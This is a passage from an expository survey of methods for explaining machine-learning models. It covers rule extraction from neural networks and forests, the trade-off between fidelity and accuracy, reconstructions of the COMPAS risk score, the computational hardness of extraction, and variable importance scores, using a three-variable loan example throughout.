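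Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many such rules were variations on a single pattern. In one of their examples, four separate rules amount to "at least three of these four conditions are true". They therefore designed a method, M-of-N, that looks for this pattern from the start. It has six steps:

1. For each unit, group the incoming connections that have similar weights.
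2. Replace the weights in each group with the group's average.
3. Remove the groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when the units switch on.
5. Write one rule for each unit, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weighted count with a plain "at least M of these N".

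In Towell and Shavlik's illustration, a unit has seven inputs. The first two steps sort its connections into a group of four with a weight of 1.1 each and a group of three with a weight of 6.1 each. If only one of the three strong inputs is on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the unit's threshold. If two are on, the total is at least 12.2, which is above it. The four weak inputs therefore never affect whether the total passes the threshold, and the rule is that at least two of the three strong inputs must be on.

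The method needs units that are almost fully on or fully off, and it works best if each unit has a known meaning. Towell and Shavlik arranged for this by translating textbook rules about DNA into a network and then training it on examples. They assumed that training would not change the units' meanings much. One task was to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that cells cut out before they make a protein.

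For promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from the other methods compared. Nine rules replaced a network with 3,000 connections, although Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky". Their own version of the older search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the older search's rules.

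Agreement was much lower where the network had made a mistake. In those cases the M-of-N rules reproduced its output only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions, so someone looking for a network's faults would not have found most of them in the rules.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses a different technique, called validity interval analysis. The analyst sets a range for each input, and the technique calculates the ranges of values that the other units and the output can then take. If every output in the calculated range means "approve", the rule that the network approves all inputs within the set ranges is true, even for inputs nobody has tried. The technique can guarantee one rule at a time, but Craven and Shavlik pointed out that Thrun had no way to search for a concise set of rules to check.

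### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's pedagogical algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, in which each branch ends in a leaf that gives a decision. The main steps are as follows:

1. Run the network on its training cases and label each case with the network's output.
2. Start with a tree that has no questions, so that all cases are in one place.
3. Choose the place in the tree where another question could raise fidelity the most.
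4. If fewer than 1,000 cases have reached that place, generate more that fit the answers leading to it, and run the network on them.
5. Find the yes/no question that best separates the network's outputs, then try to improve it by turning it into an "at least M of N" question.
6. For each answer, run the network on further cases. If nearly all of them get the same output, make that branch a leaf. Otherwise, keep it as a candidate for another question.
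7. Stop when no candidates remain or the tree reaches a size limit.

The third step is called best-first growth. The algorithm gives each place n in the tree the score

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive there, and fidelity is the tree's current agreement with the network on those cases. A place that 40% of cases reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A place that only 10% of cases reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so it gets the next question. This matters when the tree has to stay small, because the questions go where they correct the most disagreements.

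The fourth step solves a problem with ordinary decision trees, which run out of data as they grow. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients. After five yes/no questions, an average branch would hold fewer than ten patients, too few to choose a good sixth question. TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs because the network labels them. But it draws each variable's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data, so it can generate combinations that never occur in real people.

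Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the regions of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. The largest of the four datasets had 20,000 examples and 64 variables. They limited TREPAN's trees to 15 questions and compared them with trees from C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the correct answers.

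| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congress votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

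The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every dataset, though the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They also had fewer questions, but some listed several conditions. For promoters, TREPAN's trees contained about 24 conditions on average and C4.5's about 11. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

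Their networks were tiny by current standards, with a single intermediate layer of at most 40 units. In a doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) later applied TREPAN to groups of networks and to networks that predicted numbers. Because the algorithm needs only a model's outputs, researchers could also use it on quite different kinds of model, and they soon did so in credit scoring.

### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

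Zhou showed that a set of rules cannot always maximize both fidelity and accuracy, although the evaluations of TREPAN and M-of-N treated both as goals. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules that give the same answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. If the network is 95% accurate, rules with perfect fidelity are also 95% accurate, and rules with perfect accuracy have 95% fidelity.

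Zhou and colleagues had run into this problem with their own algorithm, which gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another. Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate model that people can read. The network is only a tool, so fidelity to it is irrelevant. Researchers who want to understand how a particular network works are doing rule extraction *for* neural networks, and should ignore accuracy. Rules that outperform the network are then a bad sign, because they cannot show how it works.

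The purpose of a model-centric explanation of a lender's system is to understand the model. The lender will keep making decisions with the original model, mistakes included, so an explanation that silently corrects those mistakes makes the lender look better than it is. By this standard, Towell and Shavlik's rules have a serious defect, because their agreement with the network was low on the cases it got wrong. Their purpose, however, was to refine knowledge about DNA, and the corrections helped with that. An overall fidelity figure hides the difference in agreement between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Anyone who has records of the true outcomes can calculate fidelity separately for the model's errors, as Towell and Shavlik did.

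### The loan model as a tree

For the three-variable lender, the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady job" matches the lender's decision in six of the eight rows, so its fidelity is 75%. Both errors involve recent movers. "Approve if the applicant has savings" also has a fidelity of 75%, yet the two rules disagree about everyone who has a steady job or savings but not both, which is half of all applicants. Rules with the same fidelity can therefore describe the lender very differently.

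The smallest tree that matches all eight rows first tests whether the applicant has moved recently. It then tests savings if the applicant has moved and the job if not. This tree has three tests and four leaves. No smaller tree can be exact, because the decision depends on all three variables and each needs at least one test.

Standard tree-growing programs would not find it. They are greedy: at each step they pick the question that best separates approvals from refusals, without looking ahead. Asking about the job or savings looks useful because the approval rate differs between the two answers. Asking about the move appears to gain nothing because movers and settled applicants have the same approval rate. The program therefore starts with the job or savings, breaking the tie arbitrarily, and then has to account for the move on both sides of the tree, which ends up with five questions and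 six leaves.

| Surrogate | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Job only | 2 | 75% |
| Savings only | 2 | 75% |
| Greedy tree, cut off after two levels | 4 | 75% |
| Greedy tree, complete | 6 | 100% |
| Tree that starts with the move | 4 | 100% |

The greedy tree has four leaves, like the exact tree, but is no more faithful to the lender's model than a single question. This is due to the order of its questions, though somebody who saw only this tree might conclude that the model was too complicated for four leaves.

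Fidelity also depends on the population, as the sensitivity indices do. The job rule fails for half of the movers. If only one applicant in ten has moved, the rule is wrong for 5% of all applicants and its fidelity rises to 95%, even though it describes how the lender treats movers no better than before.

### Credit scores and COMPAS

Credit-risk evaluation was an early use of rule extraction outside the laboratory. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003), Bart Baesens, Rudy Setiono and colleagues extracted rules from networks trained on three real loan datasets. They displayed the rules as decision tables, which a credit manager could use to explain why the network had classed an applicant as a good or bad risk.

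David Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2007), in *Comprehensible Credit Scoring Models Using Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, applied TREPAN and other techniques to support vector machines, which separate good and bad risks with a boundary that can be too complicated to describe in words. The extracted rules performed only slightly worse than the original models. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, cite this article for the claim that in many credit scoring applications, banking regulators require models to be comprehensible as a whole. Martens and colleagues described this only as a regulatory recommendation.

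If a bank replaces the complicated model with the extracted rules, customers and regulators can read the rules it uses to make decisions. This is Zhou's extraction *using* a model, and its drawback is the small loss of performance. If the bank keeps the original model and publishes the rules as an explanation of it, the relevant measure is fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same result as the model. Applicants for whom the two disagree will read a rule that did not apply to them.

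Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved on how TREPAN generates cases. They fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the real inputs, which preserves some of the correlations between variables, and drew new cases from it to choose each question in the tree. On a model of diabetes risk and a controller that balances a pole on a cart, their trees approximated the originals more closely than those of several rival methods. The diabetes tree also exposed a doubtful causal pattern in the model, and a physician confirmed the problem.

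All these methods work only if the analyst can submit new cases. Outsiders studying a commercial risk score often have only a file of past scores. The best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of more than 7,000 people who had been arrested in Broward County, Florida. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and criminal history.

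Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used such files to imitate scoring models they could not query. They trained one transparent model to predict the black box's score and another to predict the actual outcome, such as a new arrest. Each model added up a separate curve for each variable and terms for selected pairs of variables, so the researchers could compare the curves directly. If the curve for age falls steeply in the imitation of the score but only gently in the model of real outcomes, the score probably gives youth more weight than the outcomes justify. They applied the method to COMPAS, to data from the lending company Lending Club and to two sets of police data.

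A surrogate built in this way can use only the variables in the file, but the original model may have used others. Tan and colleagues proposed a test for missing variables. If cases that score higher than the surrogate predicts also tend to turn out worse than the outcome model predicts, some missing variable probably affects both the score and the outcome. The test suggested that ProPublica's file lacked at least one important input to COMPAS. A surrogate trained on that file could therefore attribute the missing input's effect to a recorded variable correlated with it.

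Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that this kind of inference had already gone wrong. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and found a sharp lower boundary that followed a curve, although the model's creator had described a linear dependence on age. They took the curve to be the age component of the score and subtracted it. After they accounted for criminal history, race added little to predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, and attributed ProPublica's different conclusion to wrong assumptions about age.

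They acknowledge that their own reconstruction relies on the same incomplete file and on a guess about the model's form. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who worked for the company behind COMPAS, disputed the article's description of the instrument in a reply. The article is more convincing as a warning about reconstruction than as an account of COMPAS. Several teams had fitted the same scores reasonably well but disagreed about the logic behind them, and nobody outside the company could run the model to check which account was right. Even a finding that race was not an input would not have ended the argument about fairness, because age and criminal history can still produce higher scores for one group.

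### Exact extraction

For some models, one can extract a decision tree that matches every output. Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer did this in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree in a forest divides the variables at certain values, for instance an income of 30,000. Together, these cuts divide the possible inputs into a grid, and the forest gives every case in a cell the same decision. The task is then to find the smallest tree that gives each cell the same decision as the forest.

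Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm works on rectangular blocks of cells. If all the cells in a block have the same decision, the block needs only one leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every cut:

leaves(block) = the smallest value, over all cuts, of leaves(one side) + leaves(other side)

The algorithm stores the answer for each block to avoid solving it twice, and it uses other shortcuts to skip cuts that cannot lead to the best tree. For the loan model, the whole block has eight cells. Cutting it by job or by savings gives 3 + 3 = 6 leaves, while cutting it by the move gives 2 + 2 = 4. The algorithm therefore finds the four-leaf tree, which the greedy method misses because it chooses each cut for its immediate gain and ignores what that cut makes possible later.

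Vidal and Schiffer tested the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The smallest single tree that matched the forest exactly had about 12 leaves for a set of astronomical signals, 37 for the COMPAS records and 39 for a set of home-equity credit applications. For a breast cancer dataset it had about 890, although the ten trees in a forest can have at most 80 leaves in total. Removing branches that no training case reached made the trees much smaller, usually with little effect on accuracy. However, a pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, and a future applicant might fall in one of the removed branches.

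Unlike the estimates that Edwards and Veale had in mind, an exact tree leaves nothing out, but it can be too large for a person to understand. A patient reader could follow a tree with 37 leaves, but one with 890 is unlikely to give anyone an overall picture. Commercial forests often contain hundreds of deep trees rather than ten shallow ones.

Exact methods for neural networks run into the same difficulty. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a procedure that converts a network into a list of rules with 100% fidelity by design. A shorter list, made from a subset of the rules, had lower fidelity but still agreed with the network more often than TREPAN did on most datasets. The first few rules accounted for most of the agreement, so a reader could get a rough picture quickly, and the many remaining rules covered the exceptions.

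*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) instead converts a network exactly into a decision tree. This works because many networks consist of units that are either off or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. Once the states of all units are known, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum, so the tree can branch on the state of one unit after another. Each branch tests a weighted combination of variables, such as whether 0.3 × income − 0.7 × debt exceeds 2, which is harder to interpret than a test of income alone. With 100 units there are also up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, although many may be impossible.

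Weijia Shi, Andy Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled networks with yes/no inputs and units into logic circuits. One form of circuit is a decision diagram, which resembles a tree except that branches can rejoin, saving a lot of space. A unit with 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion possible cases. If its weights are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the running total of its weighted inputs never exceeds 300. The diagram then needs at most 301 positions at each input, one for each possible total, or about 9,000 altogether. Combining the diagrams of many units can still produce an enormous diagram.

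A circuit of this kind is mainly useful for calculation. An auditor could use one to count exactly how many types of applicant a model would approve, or to find out whether changing one answer ever reverses a decision. A surrogate with 95% fidelity cannot show whether such reversals exist, since they might all lie in the 5% of cases where it disagrees with the model.

### How hard extraction is

Better programming is unlikely to stop exact trees from becoming large or slow to find. Zhou reports that Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, and so is extracting them directly from the data. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer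 scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

Vidal and Schiffer proved that finding the smallest exact tree for a forest is NP-hard, which can be shown using a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any set of answers satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three yes/no conditions to hold. For a list of k clauses, we can build a forest with one small tree per clause, which votes to approve when that clause is satisfied, and k − 1 trees that always vote to refuse. Approval needs at least k of the 2k − 1 votes, so the forest approves exactly those applicants whose answers satisfy every clause. If no such answers exist, the forest refuses everyone, and the smallest exact tree is a single leaf marked "refuse". Anyone who could always find the smallest tree quickly could therefore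 solve 3-SAT quickly.

The same forest shows that even checking a rule is hard. The rule "Refuse everyone" is correct for the forest only if no set of answers satisfies the clauses. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that people can often evaluate a network only one input at a time, so they don't know how it behaves between those inputs. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

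In *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023), Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved that finding a small decision tree that closely approximates a black box is NP-hard in general, even if the analyst can query the black box, as TREPAN does, and a small exact tree exists. TREPAN runs quickly because it builds its tree greedily, without guaranteeing that it finds the best one.

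Some results in this area relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) used a version of the hypothesis to set a minimum running time for building a small tree that approximates a given function. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that one of its Claude models found. The specific running times in the 2022 paper are therefore no longer supported.

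The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. If P ≠ NP, which remains unproven, they imply that no polynomial-time method exists. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are faster than exponential but do not run in polynomial time, so they do not settle P versus NP. All these results concern the worst case, and particular cases can be easier. Vidal and Schiffer found optimal trees for real datasets, and the loan model's three questions are easy to handle.

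### Recent methods

Exact and readable rules for a whole model are often out of reach, so many researchers give up exactness, readability or full coverage. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) gave up full coverage, because they expected the boundary between approval and refusal to be simpler near one applicant's file than across all possible inputs. Their method generates cases similar to that file, fits a small tree to the black box's decisions on them, and reads a rule off the tree. In their example, a 22-year-old without a job asks for a loan of 10,000, and the rule refuses applicants who are 25 or younger, have no job and want more than 5,000. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* also says that local rules are more faithful than global ones. But local rules may overlap or contradict each other, and the public cannot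 learn from any one of them how the lender treats all applicants.

Youssouf Emine, Alexandre Forel and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, also reproduced the whole model's predictions exactly, but allowed more than one tree. Their algorithm removes trees from a large ensemble, adjusts the weights of the rest, and searches for any input on which the smaller ensemble predicts differently. If it finds one, it adds that input to the cases the smaller ensemble must match and tries again. When it can find no more, the two ensembles make identical predictions. The ensembles shrank considerably in their experiments, so the method could serve as a first step before extraction, although an ensemble of a few dozen trees is still a black box to most readers.

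ReasonX, the 2026 system with the three-question tree, reduces the need to read the whole tree. Users can query the tree and add their own conditions, such as that age cannot decrease. They could ask what separates approved from refused applicants within a certain group and receive only the relevant rules. The answers are exact for the tree, but if the tree is a surrogate, they can be wrong about the original model where the two differ.

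Image networks pose a further problem, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Parth Padalkar and Gopal Gupta (2025) gave an image classifier an extra layer whose units tend to respond to recognisable visual concepts, then extracted rules based on which concepts are present. The rules are short, but only as clear as the labels people attach to the units, much as Towell and Shavlik's rules depended on units keeping their meanings.

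The extra layer changes the network to make extraction possible, and some researchers go further. AIhub's *tell explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) presents a neural network that its designers can transform directly into logical statements. It contrasts this with an earlier approach, Logic Explained Networks, which derives its explanations only after training. The rules from the directly transformable network come from the model's own structure, so they need not differ from the model's behavior as a surrogate's rules can.

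However, a lender would have to replace its existing model with such a network, and the rules would not explain decisions the old model had already made. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that replacing a black box may not be possible, particularly when a system combines several models. A bank might use one model to estimate the risk of default and another to estimate the profit from a loan, then use a cut-off to turn the two estimates into a decision. Rules extracted from the risk model alone would be faithful to that model but could still mislead an applicant about why the bank refused the loan.

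## Variable importance scores, since random forests in 2001

The smallest single tree that reproduces a random forest can have hundreds of leaves, too many for a reader to take in. A list of variable importance scores is far shorter, with one number per variable. These scores became common with random forests, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001.

To grow each tree in a forest, a program draws a random sample of the training cases. At every step, it picks the best question to ask about any one of a random selection of the variables. The forest then takes a majority vote of its trees, or averages their predictions if it predicts a number. *ShadowVIMP*, a 2026 paper on choosing variables with forests, explains that each tree's sample leaves out some cases, called its "out-of-bag" cases. The tree has never learned from them, so they can be used to test its accuracy.

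### Two scores for a forest

Impurity importance comes from the questions in the trees. A group of cases is pure if all of them have the same outcome. If the lender approves a share p of the group, a common measure of the group's impurity is

2 × p × (1 − p)

Impurity is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. Each question divides a group into two that are purer on average. The program weights the reduction in impurity by the share of cases that reach the question and credits it to the variable in the question. A variable's score is the sum of its credits over all the trees.

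The three-variable lender illustrates a drawback. The table below compares its exact four-leaf tree with the six-leaf tree, which here splits on the job, then savings, then the move.

| Tree | Steady job | Savings | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leaves, move first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Six leaves, job first | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Both trees give every applicant the same decision, but the move has the lowest score in one and the highest in the other. Impurity importance therefore depends on the arrangement of a tree's questions as well as on its decisions. A forest averages over many arrangements, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

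Breiman's other score requires only that the analyst can run the model, so it works for models of any kind. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of cases with known outcomes and record its accuracy.
2. Take the column of values for one variable, such as income, and shuffle it, so that people receive each other's incomes at random.
3. Leave the other columns alone, and do not retrain the model.
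4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its outputs with the original outcomes.
5. Subtract the new accuracy from the old one. The difference is the variable's score.
6. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results, since a single shuffle can be unusual.
7. Restore the column and move on to the next variable.

Breiman tested each tree in a forest only on its out-of-bag cases. For models that predict a number, the analyst uses the rise in error instead of the fall in accuracy.

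Suppose we treat the lender's own decisions as correct, so the model starts with 100% accuracy. Shuffling a variable has, on average, the same effect as replacing its values at random, as Datta and colleagues did. For this lender, doing so to any of the three variables reverses a quarter of the decisions, so each variable scores 25 percentage points.

The tie is correct, and the scores detect the effect of the move, which a first-order Sobol′ index misses. But they don't show how the variables work together. A second lender might approve anybody with at least two of three advantages: a steady job, savings and a settled address. Its three scores would also be 25, 25 and 25, yet it would decide a quarter of all applications differently. For example, it would approve an applicant who has savings but no job and has not moved, whom the first lender would refuse.

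Analysts usually compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, so a score measures how much a variable helps the model to be right. If a lender's model penalised people for moving, and movers repaid as reliably as everyone else, shuffling that variable could change many decisions without lowering accuracy. The score could even be negative. The model's own outputs are the better benchmark for finding out what drives its decisions, just as fidelity is a better test than accuracy for extracted rules.

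### Many-valued and correlated variables

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, warned that a forest's scores are unreliable when the variables differ in scale or number of categories. This is partly because variables with more possible splits have more chances to separate the outcomes well by luck. A yes/no variable can divide a group of cases in only one way, while a variable with 25 unordered categories, such as postcodes, can divide cases into two groups in more than 16 million ways. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data From PISA*, a study of computer-based school tests, describes this as a bias of impurity importance towards variables with many possible splits.

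Shuffling importance can also favour variables with many categories, at least in standard forests, although the same study describes it as free from this bias. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, report that Strobl and colleagues found the bias in the out-of-bag shuffling score. A forest that has made unhelpful splits on such a variable can lose accuracy when the analyst shuffles it. For impurity importance, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, devised a correction that removes the effect of the number of categories and takes almost no extra time.

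Correlation between variables was harder to deal with. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) identified two reasons why correlated variables score too high. Trees tend to select variables that are correlated with influential ones as they grow. Shuffling then raises these variables' scores further, because it breaks their connection with the other variables as well as with the outcome.

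Their remedy was to shuffle a variable only among cases with similar values of the variables correlated with it. To measure the importance of income when income is correlated with age, an analyst would swap incomes among people in their twenties, then among people in their thirties, and so on. The resulting conditional score measures how much income improves predictions when age is already known.

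Whether the original score is wrong depends on the question it is used to answer. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a 2014 letter to a journal, partly defends it. A variable with no effect of its own can score highly because it is correlated with an influential one, and the letter calls this "not outright wrong", though it may surprise people used to regression. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, a 2010 simulation study, likewise concludes that the higher scores may be a bias or a benefit depending on the application. A geneticist looking for the region of a chromosome that causes a disease may want a whole cluster of correlated markers to score highly, but someone investigating whether a lender uses applicants' ethnicity needs to know which of the correlated variables the model uses.

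Correlation can also make scores too low. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* points out that a variable may appear unimportant when a model can get the same prediction from several different combinations of variables. If a forest spreads its splits over ten near-copies of income, shuffling one of them may barely reduce its accuracy.

### Judging people who do not exist

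Suppose the lender keeps its rule but its applicants change, so that everybody with a steady job has savings and nobody else does. Half of the applicants have both, and half of each group has moved recently. Shuffling the job column now creates two kinds of applicant that don't exist, those with a job but no savings and those with savings but no job. The job still scores 25 points, and all the errors behind that score come from such applicants.

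The move's score falls to zero because the move affected only applicants with exactly one of the two assets, and none remain. The lender's rule has not changed, but a reader who saw the score drop from 25 to 0 might wrongly think the lender had stopped asking about the move.

Hooker and Mentch give another example of this problem. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy to measure its importance makes the model assess pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Our lender has a definite rule for impossible applicants, but a learned model's outputs for them are close to arbitrary. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness.

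To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten variables whose true weights they had chosen. The first five had equal weights. When all the variables were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three with the same weight, and often above a variable whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models still ranked the variables correctly.

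A second simulation showed why. The outcome depended on only one variable, but another was strongly correlated with it, so nearly all the cases lay along a diagonal. Shuffling moved many cases into the two empty corners. A tree predicts by averaging the training cases in the same leaf, and for a case in an empty corner these come from one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest's predictions there therefore changed with the irrelevant variable, which inflated its importance score. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead varied widely from one training run to the next, and this variation inflated the importance scores computed by shuffling.

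For a linear model, a formula shows what the two kinds of shuffling measure. If β is the weight of variable X and the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the average scores per case are

ordinary shuffling: 2 × β² × Var(X)

conditional shuffling: 2 × β² × Var(X | the other variables)

The ordinary score depends on the weight of X and on how much X varies, whereas the conditional score replaces that overall variance with the variance of X among cases with the same values for all the other variables. If those variables nearly determine X, the conditional variance is close to zero, and so is the conditional score, however large the weight is.

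### Dropping a variable and retraining

An analyst can avoid impossible cases by deleting a variable from the data, training a new model and measuring the loss of accuracy. Statisticians had long done this with simple models. In 2018, Jing Lei and colleagues suggested it for learned models in general, under the name "leave one covariate (variable) out", or LOCO.

| Score | Job and savings unrelated: job, savings, move | Job and savings always together: job, savings, move |
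|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 0 |
| Conditional shuffling | 25, 25, 25 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dropping and retraining | 25, 25, 25 | 0, 0, 0 |

When job and savings are unrelated, all three methods agree. When they always go together, a model retrained without one of them uses the other and performs just as well. A model retrained without both could only guess and would score 50 points lower, but somebody who read only the bottom row might conclude that the lender could ignore everything. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing pairs of correlated variables together, which is the most reliable check they know.

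Ordinary shuffling measures how much an existing model uses a variable. Retraining creates a new model, never used to make decisions, to measure how much the variable is needed for accurate prediction. A lender might truthfully report that its accuracy stays the same when it retrains without applicants' gender. This shows that the lender didn't need to use gender, but the model in use may still rely on it. Hooker and Mentch's methods help a scientist who wants to know which variables carry information about a disease, but a refused applicant has more reason to ask about the model used to refuse them.

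Retraining also takes a lot of computation for large models. One variant shuffles the variable before retraining, which keeps the number of variables the same and makes the old and new models easier to compare. Hooker and Mentch tried it on hourly records of a bicycle rental scheme with 14 variables. Temperature looked important by the standard out-of-bag score but quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who used the standard score to shorten the list of variables might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

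### A range instead of one number

If several models predict equally well, an importance score for one of them may say little about the others. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici made this the starting point of *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). They called a model's dependence on a variable "model reliance", and defined it mainly as a ratio:

model reliance = error with the variable shuffled ÷ error with its real values

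A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference. They then considered the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the best. The set is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The lowest and highest reliance in this set form a range, which they called model class reliance.

Our lender makes no errors by its own standard, so we can't compute a ratio and have to use the loss of accuracy instead. Suppose again that jobs and savings always go together. The lender's rule is then perfectly accurate, but so are "approve if the applicant has a steady job" and "approve if the applicant has savings". Shuffling the job column lowers accuracy by 25 points for the lender's rule, 50 for the job rule and 0 for the savings rule, so the range for the job is 0 to 50 points. The range for the move is 0 to 0, because no perfectly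 accurate model loses accuracy when the analyst shuffles that column.

Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to the Broward County criminal records behind the COMPAS dispute, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race. An outsider who cannot run a secret model can still calculate the range of reliance among models that predict about as well. If the lowest reliance on race in that range is above zero, every good model of that type uses race, and the secret model presumably does too if it belongs to that type. If the lowest is zero, the secret model may or may not use race, but its owner cannot argue that accuracy requires it.

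In *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), Jiayun Dong and Rudin used importance scores to choose a model rather than to describe a finished one. They plotted the importance of the variables for models in the set, instead of summarising the set by its extremes, so that a designer can see which combinations are available. For predicting reoffending, they argue, a designer should choose a model that relies on neither race nor gender if the set contains one, since the loss of accuracy is arguably negligible. The method does not help with variables that stand in for race, such as an address.

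The range depends on the data, however. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that the existing scores for sets of good models were unstable, so a slightly different sample of people could change them. To deal with another kind of uncertainty, Brian Williamson and colleagues defined a variable's importance as the gap between the best possible predictions with and without it, and worked out confidence intervals for this gap. A confidence interval gives the range of values consistent with the sample, which helps show whether a small score could be zero. Like scores from retraining, though, these intervals describe how useful a variable is for prediction in the data, not how a particular lender's model uses it.

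By 2024 there were enough methods that Fiona Ewald and colleagues published a guide to choosing among them for scientific work. Its main advice is to decide first what kind of association one wants to learn about, because the methods measure different kinds. If a lender publishes "importance scores" without naming the method, readers can't properly interpret them.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) continue the argument about shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They write that errors from impossible cases appear in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance. Rudin is a co-author, although her earlier work with Fisher and Dominici relied mostly on ordinary shuffling. The paper proposes three replacements: a conditional version of model reliance; a method using "knockoffs", artificial copies of a variable that have the same relationships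 with the other variables but carry no extra information about the outcome; and a restricted version of accumulated local effects, the curves that change each person's value only slightly. According to the paper's theory and experiments, these methods reduce or eliminate the problem. But scores that stay closer to real cases can show less about which of two inseparable variables a model uses.

*ShadowVIMP* controls for the number of tests when selecting variables, because an analyst who tests thousands of variables will find some that look important by luck. This is more useful to a biologist with thousands of genes than to a lender with a few dozen variables. Other researchers have used Shapley values instead.

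### Durham's custody tool

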